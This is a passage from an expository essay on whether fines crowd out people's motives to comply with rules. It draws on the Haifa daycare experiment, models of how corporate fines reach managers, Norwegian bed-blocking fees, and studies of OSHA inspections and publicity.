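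A ticket is a reward, so the result does not automatically apply to fines, but the reasoning may. Colleagues who would have confronted a worker for skipping a safety check might say nothing if the company has already fined him. In that case r falls, even though he has learned nothing new about the worst his employer can do.

### Why removing the fine may not restore the motive

Each explanation gives a different reason why behaviour might not recover. Parents who have learned that an owner is mild can't unlearn it. Gneezy and Rustichini's social-norm account explains the continued lateness less easily, because the norm of accepting free help with restraint should have applied once late pick-ups were free again. Parents had needed only two or three weeks to double their lateness after the fine began, which counted against the possibility that four weeks was too short for them to readjust.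 Gneezy and Rustichini so proposed a further norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity", under which people who have bought a service go on treating it as something for sale and take a lot of it when the price is zero.

Gneezy and Rustichini admitted that needing three norms to explain three facts is not ideal, and said that the real test would be independent evidence that people hold these norms. The game-theoretic explanation is simpler, because it accounts for all three facts with a single change in what parents believe, but that doesn't make it true.

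They also described how lateness could persist without any lasting change in attitudes. A teacher already waiting with one child is hardly worse off if a second parent is late. A parent therefore has good reason to hurry when almost everyone else is punctual, because being late would impose the whole burden, but has less reason when several others are usually late. Either pattern can sustain itself, and a temporary fine may move a centre from punctuality to lateness. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, reputation can have a similar effect, because being late reveals less about a person's character when many others are late too.

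If parents keep arriving late because they all expect other parents to be late, an owner might be able to restore punctuality by getting most of them to change at once. If they keep arriving late because they now know how little she can do to them, she would need a credible threat of a harsher penalty.

If motives stay low, removing a fine that deters violations should cause a second jump, like the rise from 48 to 88 in the invented example's table. But in the 1998 Haifa data, late pick-ups rose only a little when the fine ended, though the rise was clearer in the follow-up study. Either the NIS 10 fine was deterring very few parents by then, or it was deterring more and some of the old motive came back when it ended. Counts of late parents can't distinguish between these explanations.

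### Telling the explanations apart

Gneezy and Rustichini concluded that their data could not rule out either the game-theoretic explanation or the one based on social norms. Better tests would change one feature of the fine at a time.

To test the information explanation, centres could write the threat of expulsion for repeated lateness into every contract and then introduce a fine at half of the centres. Parents could then no longer infer from the fine that nothing worse would happen. If lateness still rose at the centres with the fine, that would be evidence against the information explanation but not against the others.

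Another test would have a city council, rather than the owners, require every centre to charge the NIS 10 fine. Parents would then learn nothing about how strict their centre's owner was or what she thought of them, so neither information nor distrust should raise lateness. The fine could still make lateness feel like a purchase, and observers would still be unsure why a parent was on time.

Experimenters could also vary whether other people can see who complied. When compliance is anonymous, a fine can't damage anyone's social image, so a backfire would suggest another cause. Self-image complicates this test, because people always observe their own behaviour. Publicity can also help a penalty to work. *Public Implementation Eliminates Detrimental Effects of Punishment on Human Cooperation* (Xiao and Houser, 2006) fits poorly with the simplest image model, in which people whose behaviour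 is more visible have more reputation to lose when a payment makes their motives unclear.

The decision frame is the easiest of the four to ask people about, as Tenbrunsel and Messick did. A more convincing study would record how people describe the choice before they make it and check whether those who changed their description are the ones who stopped complying. The survey replication of the Haifa study can't settle the matter because its fines did not increase the behaviour they punished.

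There is little direct evidence from outside the laboratory. *Crowding-Out Effects of Laws, Policies and Incentives on Compliant Behaviour* (2021), a handbook chapter, reviews research from environmental, organisational and other legal settings. It concludes that laws and incentives plausibly affect people's intrinsic motivation to comply, but that the empirical evidence for this is "still modest".

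## How a penalty reaches the people who decide inside an organisation

The parents in Haifa paid their own fines, but a company pays a fine from company funds. The fine deters the employee who decides whether to run a safety test only if something inside the company makes that employee bear part of the loss.

### Whether an organisation has a moral motive to lose

A company's moral cost, m, is that of its staff, so its size depends on who makes the final decision. If any one of five engineers can stop a launch, the most scrupulous of them in effect sets m for the whole company, but if a launch manager can overrule all five, m depends only on her scruples.

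People sometimes comply with safety rules out of routine rather than conscience. A technician may run a fire test because it is on the checklist, without any view on whether it is worth doing. A fine can't weaken a moral motive that played no part in the technician's decision, but it could lead a manager to ask what would happen if the company took the test off the list.

Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025), in *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement*, point out that a company interested only in profit can offer a manager with moral qualms a larger stake in the profits, or avoid hiring such a manager. A company that hires this way has little moral motivation left for a fine to crowd out.

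### From the company's account to the manager's bonus

A fine's deterrent effect starts to weaken before the company pays anything. The regulator has to detect the violation, and Admati and colleagues cite an estimate that only a third of frauds by large listed companies are discovered. Officials may then settle for less than they could demand because they worry about harming innocent employees and customers. Paying the fine should make the company's shares worth less, but shareholders who sold before the news broke lose nothing.

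Executives who own shares lose in proportion to their holdings. Someone with 0.1 per cent of the company bears about $60,000 of a $60 million fine. For managers below them, the effect depends largely on how the company accounts for the fine. If head office records it as a legal expense, the division that skipped a safety test may still report a good year, and its managers may collect their bonuses. An engineer on a fixed salary may lose nothing.

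As a result, a violation can benefit the person who decides on it even when it hurts the company. The battery company's fire test, for example, would cost $10 million. If the fine is now $60 million and inspectors still catch one offender in five, the expected penalty is $12 million, so skipping the test loses the company $2 million on average.

The launch manager receives 1 per cent of any saving on the project as a bonus at the end of the year, so skipping the test earns her $100,000. Inspectors take three years to find a violation. By then there is an even chance that she has left, and if she is still there, the most she can lose is that year's bonus of $150,000. (These numbers are invented too.)

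| | Company | Launch manager |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from skipping the test | $10,000,000 | $100,000 |
| Probability of bearing a loss | 1 in 5 | 1 in 10 |
| Size of that loss | $60,000,000 | $150,000 |
| Expected loss | $12,000,000 | $15,000 |
| Average result | −$2,000,000 | +$85,000 |

Doubling the fine to $120 million would increase the company's average loss from $2 million to $14 million, but would not change the manager's figures, because she cannot lose more than her bonus.

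The directors could try reclaiming the launch bonus from anyone whose violation is discovered, even after they have left. That would cost the manager another $20,000 on average, but she would still be $65,000 better off. The directors would do better to stop rewarding her for the saving.

Conscience matters more in this example than it would seem from the company's figures. The manager will run the test if she would give up more than $85,000 to avoid the guilt of skipping it, which is far less than the millions at stake for the company. But the fine can also backfire more easily, because her expected penalty is $15,000, not $12 million. If hearing that the company has budgeted for the fine lowers the amount she would give up by $20,000, the fine has made her more likely to skip the test.

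### When the violation pays for shareholders

The battery company's directors would want the manager to run the test, because the fine exceeds the saving on average. Admati and colleagues analyse the opposite case, using a mathematical model rather than a study of real companies. They assume that fines are too low to make misconduct unprofitable.

In the model, a manager divides the company's resources between a beneficial activity and a harmful one. Both earn profits, with diminishing returns. The manager dislikes effort, so the shareholders give him a share of the profits to make him work. In the paper's running example, his share is 0.4 per cent, and he puts 36 per cent of the resources into the harmful activity, which earns the company 1.8 units of profit and does 9 units of harm to everyone else.

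The government then introduces a modest fine that rises with the harmful activity. If the manager's contract stays the same, he cuts that activity to about 27 per cent of resources, and the harm falls to about 7.8. (The paper's table gives slightly lower figures, which don't quite match its own formulas.) But he also leaves some resources idle, because the fine has reduced what he earns from effort. The shareholders respond by raising his share of the profits to 0.42 per cent. He then uses all the resources again, the harmful activity rises to 30 per cent, and the harm rises to about 8.2. The new contract cancels about a third of the fine's effect, even though nobody told him to break the law and the shareholders only wanted him to work at full effort.

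A stricter duty can lead to more harm than a laxer one if both are backed by the same small, flat fine. Suppose the company pays 0.25 units whenever the harmful activity exceeds a legal limit. As the government lowers the limit from 36 per cent of resources towards 10 per cent, the company stays just inside it and the harm falls. Below about 10 per cent, obeying the limit costs more than the fine, so the company returns to 36 per cent and pays.

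Fining the manager himself looks much more promising, unless the shareholders promise to pay the fine for him, in which case he would behave as if it didn't exist. In the example he earns 0.02 units, so a personal fine of 0.04 would be twice his pay. With the legal limit at 5 per cent of resources, the shareholders would have to raise his share of the profits from 0.4 per cent to about 9.3 per cent to make the violation worthwhile for him. That would cost them 0.44 units, whereas paying his fine would cost them 0.04.

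Companies routinely promise to indemnify their managers. Admati and colleagues quote Alphabet, Google's parent company, as having agreed to indemnify its directors and executive officers "to the fullest extent permitted by Delaware law". The law excludes deliberate crimes and knowing violations from indemnification, but only after a final court judgment, and few cases get that far. Indemnities also protect managers against baseless lawsuits, so banning them would have drawbacks.

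The model has only one manager, and its shareholders know which violations are profitable. In a large company, misconduct may spread even if no one at the top has worked out whether it is profitable. Admati and colleagues mention the American bank Wells Fargo, where aggressive incentives from the top led to widespread misconduct among low-level employees. They leave companies with many layers of decision-makers to future research.

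### Executive pay and recorded violations

If pay gives executives an incentive to break rules, companies that tie their executives' wealth more closely to the share price should have more violations. Bouwmeester and Matthaei tested this in *The link between executive remuneration incentives and regulatory noncompliance*. They matched executives' pay at 684 listed American companies with a database of fines from US government agencies, which gave them 6,150 observations, each covering one company in one year. They included only companies fined at least once during the period.

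Companies that gave their executives a larger proportion of their pay in shares and options received more fines. But when Bouwmeester and Matthaei allowed for differences between years, the estimated association shrank by about four-fifths and was no longer statistically significant. Equity pay rose over much of the period, so the original association may partly reflect other things that changed at the same time. Bouwmeester and Matthaei point out that the adjustment could also have removed part of a real effect.

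The results were more consistent for a more direct measure of the incentive, the number of dollars an executive would gain or lose if the share price moved by 1 per cent. Companies where this amount was larger had more fines, whether or not the analysis allowed for differences between years. Bonuses and the estimated value of options had no clear relationship with fines. Companies with higher salaries relative to their assets had fewer fines, but this is harder to interpret. Dividing by assets makes the measure partly one of company size, and larger companies had more fines anyway. The analysis controlled for assets, but perhaps not completely.

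The study, which grew out of a master's thesis, can't show that pay caused the violations. It counts only violations that agencies detected and fined, sometimes long after the decisions behind them. Most of the fines also fell on subsidiaries, while the pay data cover only executives at the parent company, so someone like the battery company's launch manager would not appear in the data.

Bouwmeester and Matthaei also summarise research by Chircop and colleagues (2025), which linked chief executives' equity incentives to workplace misconduct, and by Gencer (2021), which found fewer violations where companies left certain cost savings out of executives' rewards. That change would have helped most in the battery example.

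### How a duty reaches the same people

A duty comes from the same regulator, but it can change what employees do without affecting anyone's bonus. The company's lawyers read the rule, compliance staff turn it into a procedure, and the engineer finds a fire test on the list of things to finish before launch. If she wants the test, she can point out that the law requires it. Without the duty, she might have to persuade her manager that this battery is dangerous enough to justify a $10 million cost.

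Professional norms can support the duty. An engineer who regards the test as part of doing the job properly will run it without thinking about inspectors, and her colleagues may think less of her if she skips it. A fine could weaken this norm if it makes her see the test as a business decision, as it did for Tenbrunsel and Messick's participants. She is less likely to see it that way if people in her part of the company never discuss the fine.

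Duties become less effective inside companies too. Compliance staff may reduce a rule to the cheapest procedure that satisfies it. If they report to the manager whose launch they are delaying, they may not insist on even that procedure. Head office may also be too far away to notice these failures. Bouwmeester and Matthaei cite a study by Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) that found more frequent visits by top executives reduced misconduct at a company's facilities.

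Fear of personal blame can influence a manager much more than the share of a fine that reaches her. Suppose the launch manager has to sign a statement that the test took place, and being caught in a false signature would end a career worth $1 million to her. With a one-in-five chance of being caught, she expects to lose $200,000, which is twice her bonus for skipping the test. Laws that make officers certify compliance rely on this kind of calculation. The threat works only if investigators can trace the decision to her and the company doesn't blame someone more junior. Admati and colleagues report that high-level managers very rarely face liability, and that prosecutors are often reluctant to charge executives or fail to convict them.

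Governments can also require companies to have compliance staff and monitoring, or encourage them with lower fines. Admati and colleagues compared these approaches in a version of their model where misconduct continues until somebody detects it. Without a compliance programme, the authorities have a 40 per cent chance of detecting misconduct in each period. A company can adopt a programme that raises this to 60 per cent and receive a 40 per cent discount on its fine.

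| | Expected harm with a higher fine | Expected harm with a fine half as large |
|---|---|---|
| No compliance programme | 7.1 | 13.1 |
| Voluntary programme with a discount | 8.7 | 10.9 |
| Compulsory programme without a discount | 5.1 | 9.4 |

With the higher fine, the voluntary programme shortens the misconduct but increases the total harm, because the discount makes each period of misconduct more profitable. With the lower fine, the discount is worth less and earlier detection matters more. The compulsory programme does better in both cases. This comparison assumes that a compulsory programme is as effective as a voluntary one, which would not be true if companies hired compliance officers only to satisfy the law and then ignored them.

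### Fining the colleague as well as the manager

This model includes only one manager. In most real companies, a fine on the company may also hurt employees who had nothing to do with the violation, so a manager who likes her colleagues might take more care. Huo and Sooy tested this in *The Effect of Sanction Target on Managers' Compliance with Regulations* with 369 people from a Canadian business school's participant pool.

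The participants were in groups of three, each with a manager, a coworker and an investor. The manager and coworker named their firm and played a game of guessing company slogans together, to give them some sense of being a team. The firm then had a profit of 75,000 units of experimental money. A regulation required the manager to pass all of it to the investor, but the regulator punished only managers who passed on less than 80 per cent.

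The manager could pass on 100 per cent, 80 per cent or nothing, and kept three-quarters of whatever she withheld. Passing on 80 per cent gained her 11,250 units at no risk. Passing on nothing gained her 56,250 but carried a 50 per cent chance of an audit and a fine of either 30,000 or 75,000 units. Even with the larger fine, passing on nothing was the most profitable choice on average. In some groups only the manager would pay the fine, while in others the coworker, who gained nothing from the violation, would also pay the same amount.

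| Manager's choice | Only the manager pays a fine | Manager and coworker both pay |
|---|---|---|
| Pass on 100 per cent | 23.5% | 9.1% |
| Pass on 80 per cent | 47.1% | 70.9% |
| Pass on nothing | 29.4% | 20.0% |

Fewer managers complied fully when the coworker was also at risk, and more did the minimum that kept them both safe. The difference in how many passed on nothing was not statistically significant. The size of the fine did not change the effect of putting the coworker at risk.

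Huo and Sooy explain the result by people's wish to think well of themselves. A manager who withholds 20 per cent when only she might have to pay a fine has to admit that she is taking the investor's money. If her coworker is also at risk, she can tell herself that she is protecting the coworker. The managers' answers to a questionnaire fit this account. When both might have to pay, concern for the coworker helped predict who chose 80 per cent, but concern for the investor did not. Participants in the other two roles showed no such shift away from full compliance when asked what they would do as managers.

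Huo and Sooy conclude that sanctions on the whole firm lower the quality of compliance, because fewer managers follow the spirit of the rule. But investors were not worse off. The reported percentages imply that managers passed on an average of 66 per cent of the profit when both managers and investors could pay, against 61 per cent when only managers could. The fall in full compliance also depends on few people, since the percentages correspond to a drop from 16 of 68 managers to 5 of 55.

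In both versions of the experiment, the manager faced the same personal fine, and the coworker's fine was additional. An ordinary corporate fine differs because managers face no personal fine when the company pays on their behalf. The experiment had no groups without a fine, so it can't show whether fining managers had already weakened their concern for the investor. It does suggest that concern for colleagues can give people an excuse for doing the minimum, though one might expect it to strengthen compliance.

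### Fines between Norwegian hospitals and municipalities

The closest real test of crowding out in organisations comes from Norwegian hospitals. Some patients who no longer need hospital treatment still need a place in a nursing home or help at home, which their municipality has to arrange. If the municipality is slow, they stay in hospital and occupy beds that other patients need, which health economists call bed-blocking.

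Holmås, Kjerstad and colleagues (2008; journal version 2010), in *Does monetary punishment crowd out pro-social motivation?*, compared two large hospitals, only one of which fined the owners of long-term care institutions when their patients stayed too long (bed-blocking). Changes to the hospitals' catchment areas then moved some care providers between the two. Bed-blocking fell among providers that moved away from the hospital with fines and rose among those that moved to it. The researchers interpreted this as fines fully crowding out pro-social motivation.

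The changes in both directions make a general trend a less likely explanation. But a provider that changes hospital also starts dealing with different staff and procedures. *Using Fees to Reduce Bed-Blocking* (Kverndokk and Melberg, 2016) reports that the alternative to fines in this study was closer cooperation, and that dedicating staff and an office to speedy transfers had a large effect on bed-blocking. The two hospitals therefore differed in more than the fine, so the result could mean that fines damage goodwill or that a good liaison office works better than a fine.

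Kverndokk and Melberg studied what happened when Norway made fees compulsory throughout the country. Before 2012, hospitals could charge a municipality only from the tenth day after a patient was ready to leave. The fee was lower than it later became, and hospitals often didn't collect it. From January 2012, municipalities owed NOK 4,000 a day from the first day. (By 2016 the fee had risen to NOK 4,505, or about €490.)

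Bed-blocking days fell by 58 per cent, from about 128,000 in 2011 to about 54,000 in 2012, and stayed well below the old level. Cases lasting four days or more became much rarer and single-day cases much more common.

The hospitals received the money, so they changed their behaviour too. They reported 94 per cent more patients as ready to move to municipal care in 2012 than in 2011, and they reported them sooner. They treated these patients for about 1.5 days less before declaring them ready than Kverndokk and Melberg had predicted from earlier practice. Kverndokk and Melberg estimate that the earlier reporting alone would have added about 50,000 bed-blocking days, so the 58 per cent must understate how much the municipalities speeded up. The estimate is rough, because the patients whom hospitals newly put in this group may have been less ill than the others in ways not reflected in their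 age, sex and diagnosis. Separate research on the reform found no significant increase in readmissions or deaths.

The reform applied everywhere at once, so there was no comparison group. Even so, it is hard to attribute a 58 per cent fall in one year to an existing trend, when hospitals were also reporting more patients and reporting them earlier.

The two Norwegian findings are compatible. Holmås and colleagues compared fines with cooperation, whereas the reform replaced a small and patchy fee with a larger one that every municipality had to pay. If the old fee had already weakened goodwill at the hospitals that charged it, the higher fee had less goodwill left to damage and gave municipalities a strong financial reason to act. Comparing hospitals that had charged the old fee with those that had not would test this. Where there had been no fee, the reform should have damaged goodwill more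 and so reduced bed-blocking by less. Kverndokk and Melberg give only national totals, which don't allow this comparison.

Experience in other countries also suggests that the fee's size and enforcement matter. England introduced a fee of £100 a day in 2003, or £120 in the south-east, but most hospitals chose not to charge it, and researchers found little evidence that it helped. Denmark made a fee of about half the Norwegian amount compulsory in 2007, but it had limited effect on bed-blocking.

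Money for new services may also explain part of the difference. In 2012 the Norwegian government moved NOK 560 million from hospital budgets to the municipalities so that they could care for the extra patients. In Kverndokk and Melberg's model, a municipality already leaving patients in hospital would use a bigger budget to leave them there longer. In practice, it may need the money before it can open another nursing-home place. One English study suggested that grants to reduce delays had more effect than the fee.

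The Norwegian fee also reached decision-makers more directly than most corporate fines do. Kverndokk and Melberg assume that a municipality pays the fee from the same budget as the care that would have avoided it. An official with that budget can compare the NOK 4,000 fee for another day in hospital with the cost of a day in a nursing home, and will see the result in the same year's accounts.

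## What fines have done to workplace safety and pollution

Most of the field evidence on how companies respond to fines comes from American factories. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which Congress created in 1970 to prevent injuries and illnesses at work, can fine employers who break its safety standards. Gray and Mendeloff (2002), in *The Declining Effects of OSHA Inspections on Manufacturing Injuries*, point out that OSHA rarely visits most workplaces and its fines are low compared with the cost of fixing many hazards. A manager who compared only the savings from leaving a hazard unfixed with the expected fine, as in Becker's model, would often not fix it. Even so, injuries have tended to fall at factories after OSHA fined them, though it is harder to tell whether the fines were the reason.

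### Injuries at fined factories

*Does Regulatory Enforcement Work?* (Gray and Scholz, 1993) used data on injuries and OSHA inspections at 6,842 large factories between 1979 and 1985. It estimated that an inspection that led to a fine reduced injuries at that factory by 22 per cent over the next few years.

Gray and Mendeloff extended the analysis to 1998. They looked at the yearly change in the number of lost-workday injuries (those that kept someone off work or restricted what they could do there). They compared factories OSHA had fined in the current year or the previous three with factories it had not, allowing for industry and for changes in employment and working hours. The estimated effect of being fined shrank in each period.

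| Estimated fall in injuries after | 1979–85 | 1987–91 | 1992–98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An inspection with a fine | 15.7% | 9.4% | 1.4% |
| An inspection with a fine, corrected for how OSHA chose factories | 22% | 15% | about 7% |
| Any inspection, with or without a fine | 7.3% | 3.1% | 0.4% |

The top and bottom rows add up the effects in the year of the inspection and the three years after it. The middle row allows for the possibility that OSHA picked factories where injuries were already increasing. The last figure in that row is preliminary and comes from only 860 factories, nearly all large. The published version (2005) gives 19, 11 and 1 per cent for inspections with a fine. Inspections without a fine had no statistically significant effect in any period.

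Gray and Mendeloff could not fully explain the decline. It appeared in nearly every type of factory and inspection, so a change in the mix of factories did not explain it. Part of it came from a change in how employers handled injuries. Fines had reduced only the injuries that kept people off work, and by 1996 about half of all lost-workday cases involved restricted duties instead of time off. The rising cost of workers' compensation, the insurance that pays injured employees, may also have led employers to prevent more injuries whether or not OSHA inspected them.

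The effect then seems to have recovered. Haviland, Burns and colleagues (2012), in *A new estimate of the impact of OSHA inspections*, studied manufacturing firms in Pennsylvania from 1998 to 2005. Inspections with fines reduced injuries by an average of 19 to 24 per cent a year in the following two years. Inspections without fines had no such effect, and neither did fines at workplaces with fewer than 20 or more than 250 employees.

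Haviland and colleagues took this as a sign that inspections had become more effective since the 1990s. But they studied only single-site firms in one state and used insurance claims, whereas the earlier research used a national survey. Almost a third of the factories in Gray and Mendeloff's 1992–98 sample had more than 500 workers, so some of the apparent recovery may come from studying smaller firms.

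In a systematic review, Tompa and colleagues (2016) similarly found strong evidence that inspections with penalties reduce injuries. They also found moderate evidence that inspections without penalties do not.

### Large companies

Fines reduce injuries least at large employers. Gray and Mendeloff estimated that in 1979–85 a fine reduced injuries by about 6 per cent a year at factories with fewer than 100 workers, but by only about 3 per cent at those with more than 500. The owner of a small firm probably notices an OSHA fine, while in a large company the fine may never come out of the budget of anyone who makes safety decisions. OSHA also inspects large factories more often, and repeated inspections of the same site tend to have less effect.

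Fines may also be too small relative to the company. *The Cost of Doing Business* (Lund and Sarin, 2020) found that companies with repeated criminal cases were much larger than other corporate offenders but paid smaller fines relative to their assets and revenue. The paper mainly concerns banks, but it begins with a safety case. In 2010 a gas pipeline owned by the Californian utility PG&E exploded and killed eight people. A jury convicted the company of multiple felonies, and the court imposed the maximum fine of $3 million and five years' probation under an outside monitor. Less than two years later, PG&E's power lines started a wildfire that killed 86 people and left the company with an estimated $30 billion in liabilities, 10,000 times the fine.

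One company's record can't show what a larger fine would have achieved, but $3 million was probably too little to change the priorities of a company that size.

### Why fined and unfined factories are hard to compare

OSHA fines factories where its inspectors find serious violations, so fined factories are usually more dangerous to begin with. Suppose factory A normally has 7 injuries a year for every 100 workers but had 10 last year, while factory B has 4 every year. Inspectors visit both and fine only A. The fine has no effect, and the next year A returns to its usual 7 while B stays at 4. Someone who compares only the two factories' injury rates after the inspection may conclude that fines increase injuries, while someone who compares the changes in those rates may conclude that the fine reduced A's injuries by 30 per cent.

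Gray and Scholz tried to address both problems by analysing changes rather than levels, and by testing whether factories were just recovering from a bad year. Some were, but allowing for this did not significantly alter the estimated effect of inspections.

The US Department of Labor's *Technical Notes for Research Synthesis* rates the evidence on cause and effect in 27 studies of OSHA as high, moderate or low. It rates none as high. It rates Gray and Scholz's study and both of the Pennsylvania studies by Haviland and colleagues as low, because fined firms probably had more hazards, or worse ones, than the comparison firms. It rates five studies as moderate, but all five estimate the effect of an inspection, not a fine.

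OSHA's procedures made the comparison worse in the early 1980s. From 1981 to 1986, inspectors on planned visits first checked a factory's injury records and left if its injury rate was below the manufacturing average. Visits that ended there never led to a fine. Many of the "inspections without a fine" in the 1979–85 data were therefore only records checks at fairly safe factories, so their small effect is unsurprising.

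The records check doesn't fully explain the effect of fines, because it did not apply when inspectors responded to a worker's complaint. In the 1979–85 data, fines after complaints had the same estimated effect as fines after planned visits, about 4.3 per cent a year.

A more basic difficulty is that OSHA almost always imposes a fine when it finds a serious violation. Gray and Mendeloff report a 95 to 99 per cent overlap between the two in the data. An employer who is fined has also just learned about a serious hazard and must correct it or risk a much larger penalty. The 22 per cent estimate combines the effects of all these things. Ordering the same repairs without a fine might have worked just as well, but inspectors did this too rarely for anyone to find out.

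### Random inspections in California

The best evidence on inspections comes from California, where the state's safety agency inspects some workplaces at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible for inspection but not chosen. Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected firms had 9 per cent fewer injuries and 26 per cent lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no effect on employment, wages, sales, credit ratings or firm survival.

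Random selection largely removes the problem with factories A and B, because a workplace's bad year doesn't affect its chance of an inspection. The study is still not a true randomised trial, because inspectors did not reach every workplace on the random list and the researchers had to choose the comparison group by matching. The Department of Labor therefore rated it moderate, but it was the only one of the five moderate studies that the reviewers considered highly relevant to OSHA's current decisions.

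The agency chose workplaces at random for inspection but did not randomise fines, so the 9 per cent is an average over inspections with and without a fine. Suppose, for illustration, that half the inspections led to a fine and the rest had no effect. The effect at fined workplaces would then be 18 per cent, close to the Pennsylvania estimate. If inspections instead worked equally well with or without a fine, the fines would have added nothing. To separate the effect of fines from that of inspections, the agency would have to choose at random which violations to fine. The same researchers later ran a large trial of federal inspections, which Arnold Ventures describes, but it also randomised the inspections rather than the fines.

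### Fewer injuries or fewer reports

Recorded injuries can fall because people stop reporting them. Suppose a factory has 50 injuries a year and reports 40. After a fine, the manager prevents two injuries but reports only 30 of the remaining 48. Actual injuries fall by 4 per cent, but reported injuries fall by 25 per cent.

During the years of the records check, employers had a reason to under-report injuries, because an inspector would leave if the recorded injury rate was low. Gray and Mendeloff cite research by Ruser and Smith, who found evidence that reported injury rates fell at some factories subject to the policy, but only at those OSHA had not inspected. This under-reporting would make fines look less effective than they were, because it would make the uninspected factories look safer.

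To improve reporting, OSHA began in 1986 to impose very large, well-publicised fines for poor record-keeping. If inspected factories then recorded their injuries more fully than others, their injury counts would have risen even if they were no more dangerous. This would again hide some of the benefit of inspections.

The Pennsylvania and California studies both used workers' compensation data, which should be more reliable than employers' reports to OSHA. Injured workers who need money have a reason to file a claim even if their employer doesn't report the injury. But employers can discourage claims, and Gray and Mendeloff suggest that some may have done so as workers' compensation insurance became more expensive.

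An employer can also keep absences down by bringing injured people back on restricted duties. If fines had mainly encouraged this, the number of restricted-duty cases should have risen after a fine. In 1979–85 it did not change, which suggests that fewer people were getting hurt. In 1987–91 there was some sign of a rise.

### Effects on companies that did not pay the fine

A fine may also make other companies more careful, which researchers call general deterrence. The studies above mostly measure specific deterrence, the effect on the company that paid. Specific deterrence can't prevent many injuries nationally if inspectors fine few workplaces. *Do OSHA Inspections Reduce Injuries?*, the working-paper version of Gray and Scholz's study, estimates that all OSHA enforcement reduced injuries in their sample by only about 2 per cent. About 8 per cent of the factories received a fine in any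 one year, and 8 per cent of a 22 per cent reduction is just under 2 per cent.

Scholz and Gray, in *A Behavioral Approach to Compliance*, measured how penalties affected both the factories that were fined and those that were not. They predicted that 10 per cent more inspections with penalties would reduce accidents by 2 per cent. If their estimates are right, most of that reduction must come from factories that took more care without being fined. They also found that the probability of a penalty and its size had different effects on accidents, whereas in Becker's model the two should matter equally to a company that is indifferent to risk.

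The best-known study of this kind on pollution, Shimshack and Ward (2005), looked at American pulp and paper mills that discharge waste water. It found that after regulators fined one mill, other mills in the same state also violated their pollution limits less often, and the effect on them was almost as strong as on the fined mill. Non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect. Shimshack and Ward argue that a fine deters other mills because it gives the regulator a reputation for being strict.

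Studies that compare fined companies with unfined ones have a further problem, because a fine can also improve the behaviour of companies that weren't fined. If both groups improve equally, the comparison will show no difference, and the fine will seem to have failed.

How news of a penalty reaches other companies is unclear. *Building Better Compliance*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, describes a survey in which Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan asked managers about a penalty case that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had announced. The managers worked in the same state and industry as the company in the case, but only about 40 per cent had heard of it. They also knew of far fewer cases in general than the EPA had completed. Those who knew most about enforcement were no more likely than the others to report taking steps to improve compliance.

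The survey fits poorly with the idea that managers track fines and adjust their behaviour to the expected penalty. It doesn't rule out general deterrence, because a company's lawyers or consultants may tighten its procedures when a regulator becomes stricter, without telling managers about any particular case. Mendeloff and Gray (2005) cite the same survey to support a different idea, that an inspection reminds firms of their legal and moral obligations. On that view, a penalty could support the moral motive that penalties are said to crowd out.

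Fines have left compliance with environmental law far from universal. *Building Better Compliance* reports that when the EPA inspected several hundred randomly selected facilities in the early 2000s, the proportion that broke the rule inspectors were checking ranged from about 35 per cent for hazardous waste to slightly over 60 per cent for water pollution. Some of these violations may have been minor.

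Regulation can still greatly reduce pollution. In a separate study across several countries, Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton found reductions of 80 to 90 per cent or more in some discharges, and attributed them to regulation rather than to pressure from communities and activists. This is evidence of the combined effect of rules and penalties, so it doesn't show how much the penalties contributed.

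### Publicity without a larger fine

Companies may care less about paying a fine than about the publicity it brings. In 2009 OSHA began issuing press releases about employers that had violated its rules. According to the trade magazine Safety+Health, the policy required a release whenever the fine was at least $40,000, and OSHA sent it to local news outlets and industry publications.

The threshold lets researchers study publicity separately from money. A company fined $41,000 pays hardly more than one fined $39,000, but only the first is likely to appear in the local paper. If the two are otherwise alike, any later difference between them should come from the publicity. The comparison would fail if, for example, inspectors pushed fines over $40,000 whenever they thought a company deserved to be in the news.

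In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) used this cutoff to study how press releases affected other workplaces. Those workplaces complied substantially better and had fewer injuries. He calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the improvement in compliance from one press release. JLC, a magazine for the building trade, reports that compliance at other facilities improved by 73 per cent, more than if OSHA had inspected each of them.

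Johnson's evidence suggests that employers were trying to avoid costly reactions from their own workers, such as quitting or demanding higher pay after reading that a nearby plant was dangerous. The effect may therefore depend on who reads the news and what they can do about it. An American Economic Association article on the study notes that weaker unions and struggling local newspapers could make press releases less effective.

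These results seem to conflict with the survey in which most managers had not heard of a fine in their industry. Distance may explain the difference. Managers were asked about one case in their state, possibly at a plant hundreds of miles away, whereas OSHA sent its press releases to local papers.

In the model from the earlier sections, publicity increases a company's loss of image, or its fear of how workers will react, without changing the fine. But neighbouring employers also learn from a press release that OSHA is active in their area and imposes fines of $40,000 or more. Johnson's comparison of publicised fines with unpublicised ones of nearly the same size therefore can't fully separate the fear of embarrassment from the fear of a fine. Every company in the press releases also had to pay a fine, so the study doesn't show what publicity would achieve on its own.

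### Crowding out in companies that already face fines

The parents in Haifa became less punctual after a fine, but none of these studies found that companies became less safe after one. On this evidence, fining a regulated company does not cause full crowding out, and it probably improves safety at small and medium-sized factories.

Parents in Haifa who paid the NIS 10 fine could be late again the next day on the same terms, whereas a factory owner who pays an OSHA fine still has to fix the hazard and faces a much larger penalty for leaving it. The owner therefore can't take the fine as a sign that the worst is over, and would find it difficult to treat it as the price of keeping an unguarded machine. This may explain why OSHA fines had a different effect from the fines in Haifa.

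But these studies do not test what happens when a fine is first introduced, as it was in Haifa. OSHA could already fine any factory that broke its rules years before the data in the federal studies begin, so the unfined factories also faced the threat of a fine. If that threat had already led managers to treat safety as a business decision, it would have done so in both groups, and comparing them would not reveal it. The earlier Norwegian hospital study, which reported full crowding out, comes closer to testing the effect of a new fine.

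These studies can't rule out partial crowding out either, because nobody has estimated what OSHA's fines would have achieved if they had left employers' other motives for safety intact. Becker's model could in principle supply that figure, but it would predict very little effect from small fines and rare inspections. Except for the 1990s, most of the estimated effects are larger than that. Fines, or the inspections that come with them, therefore seem to do more than add a cost.

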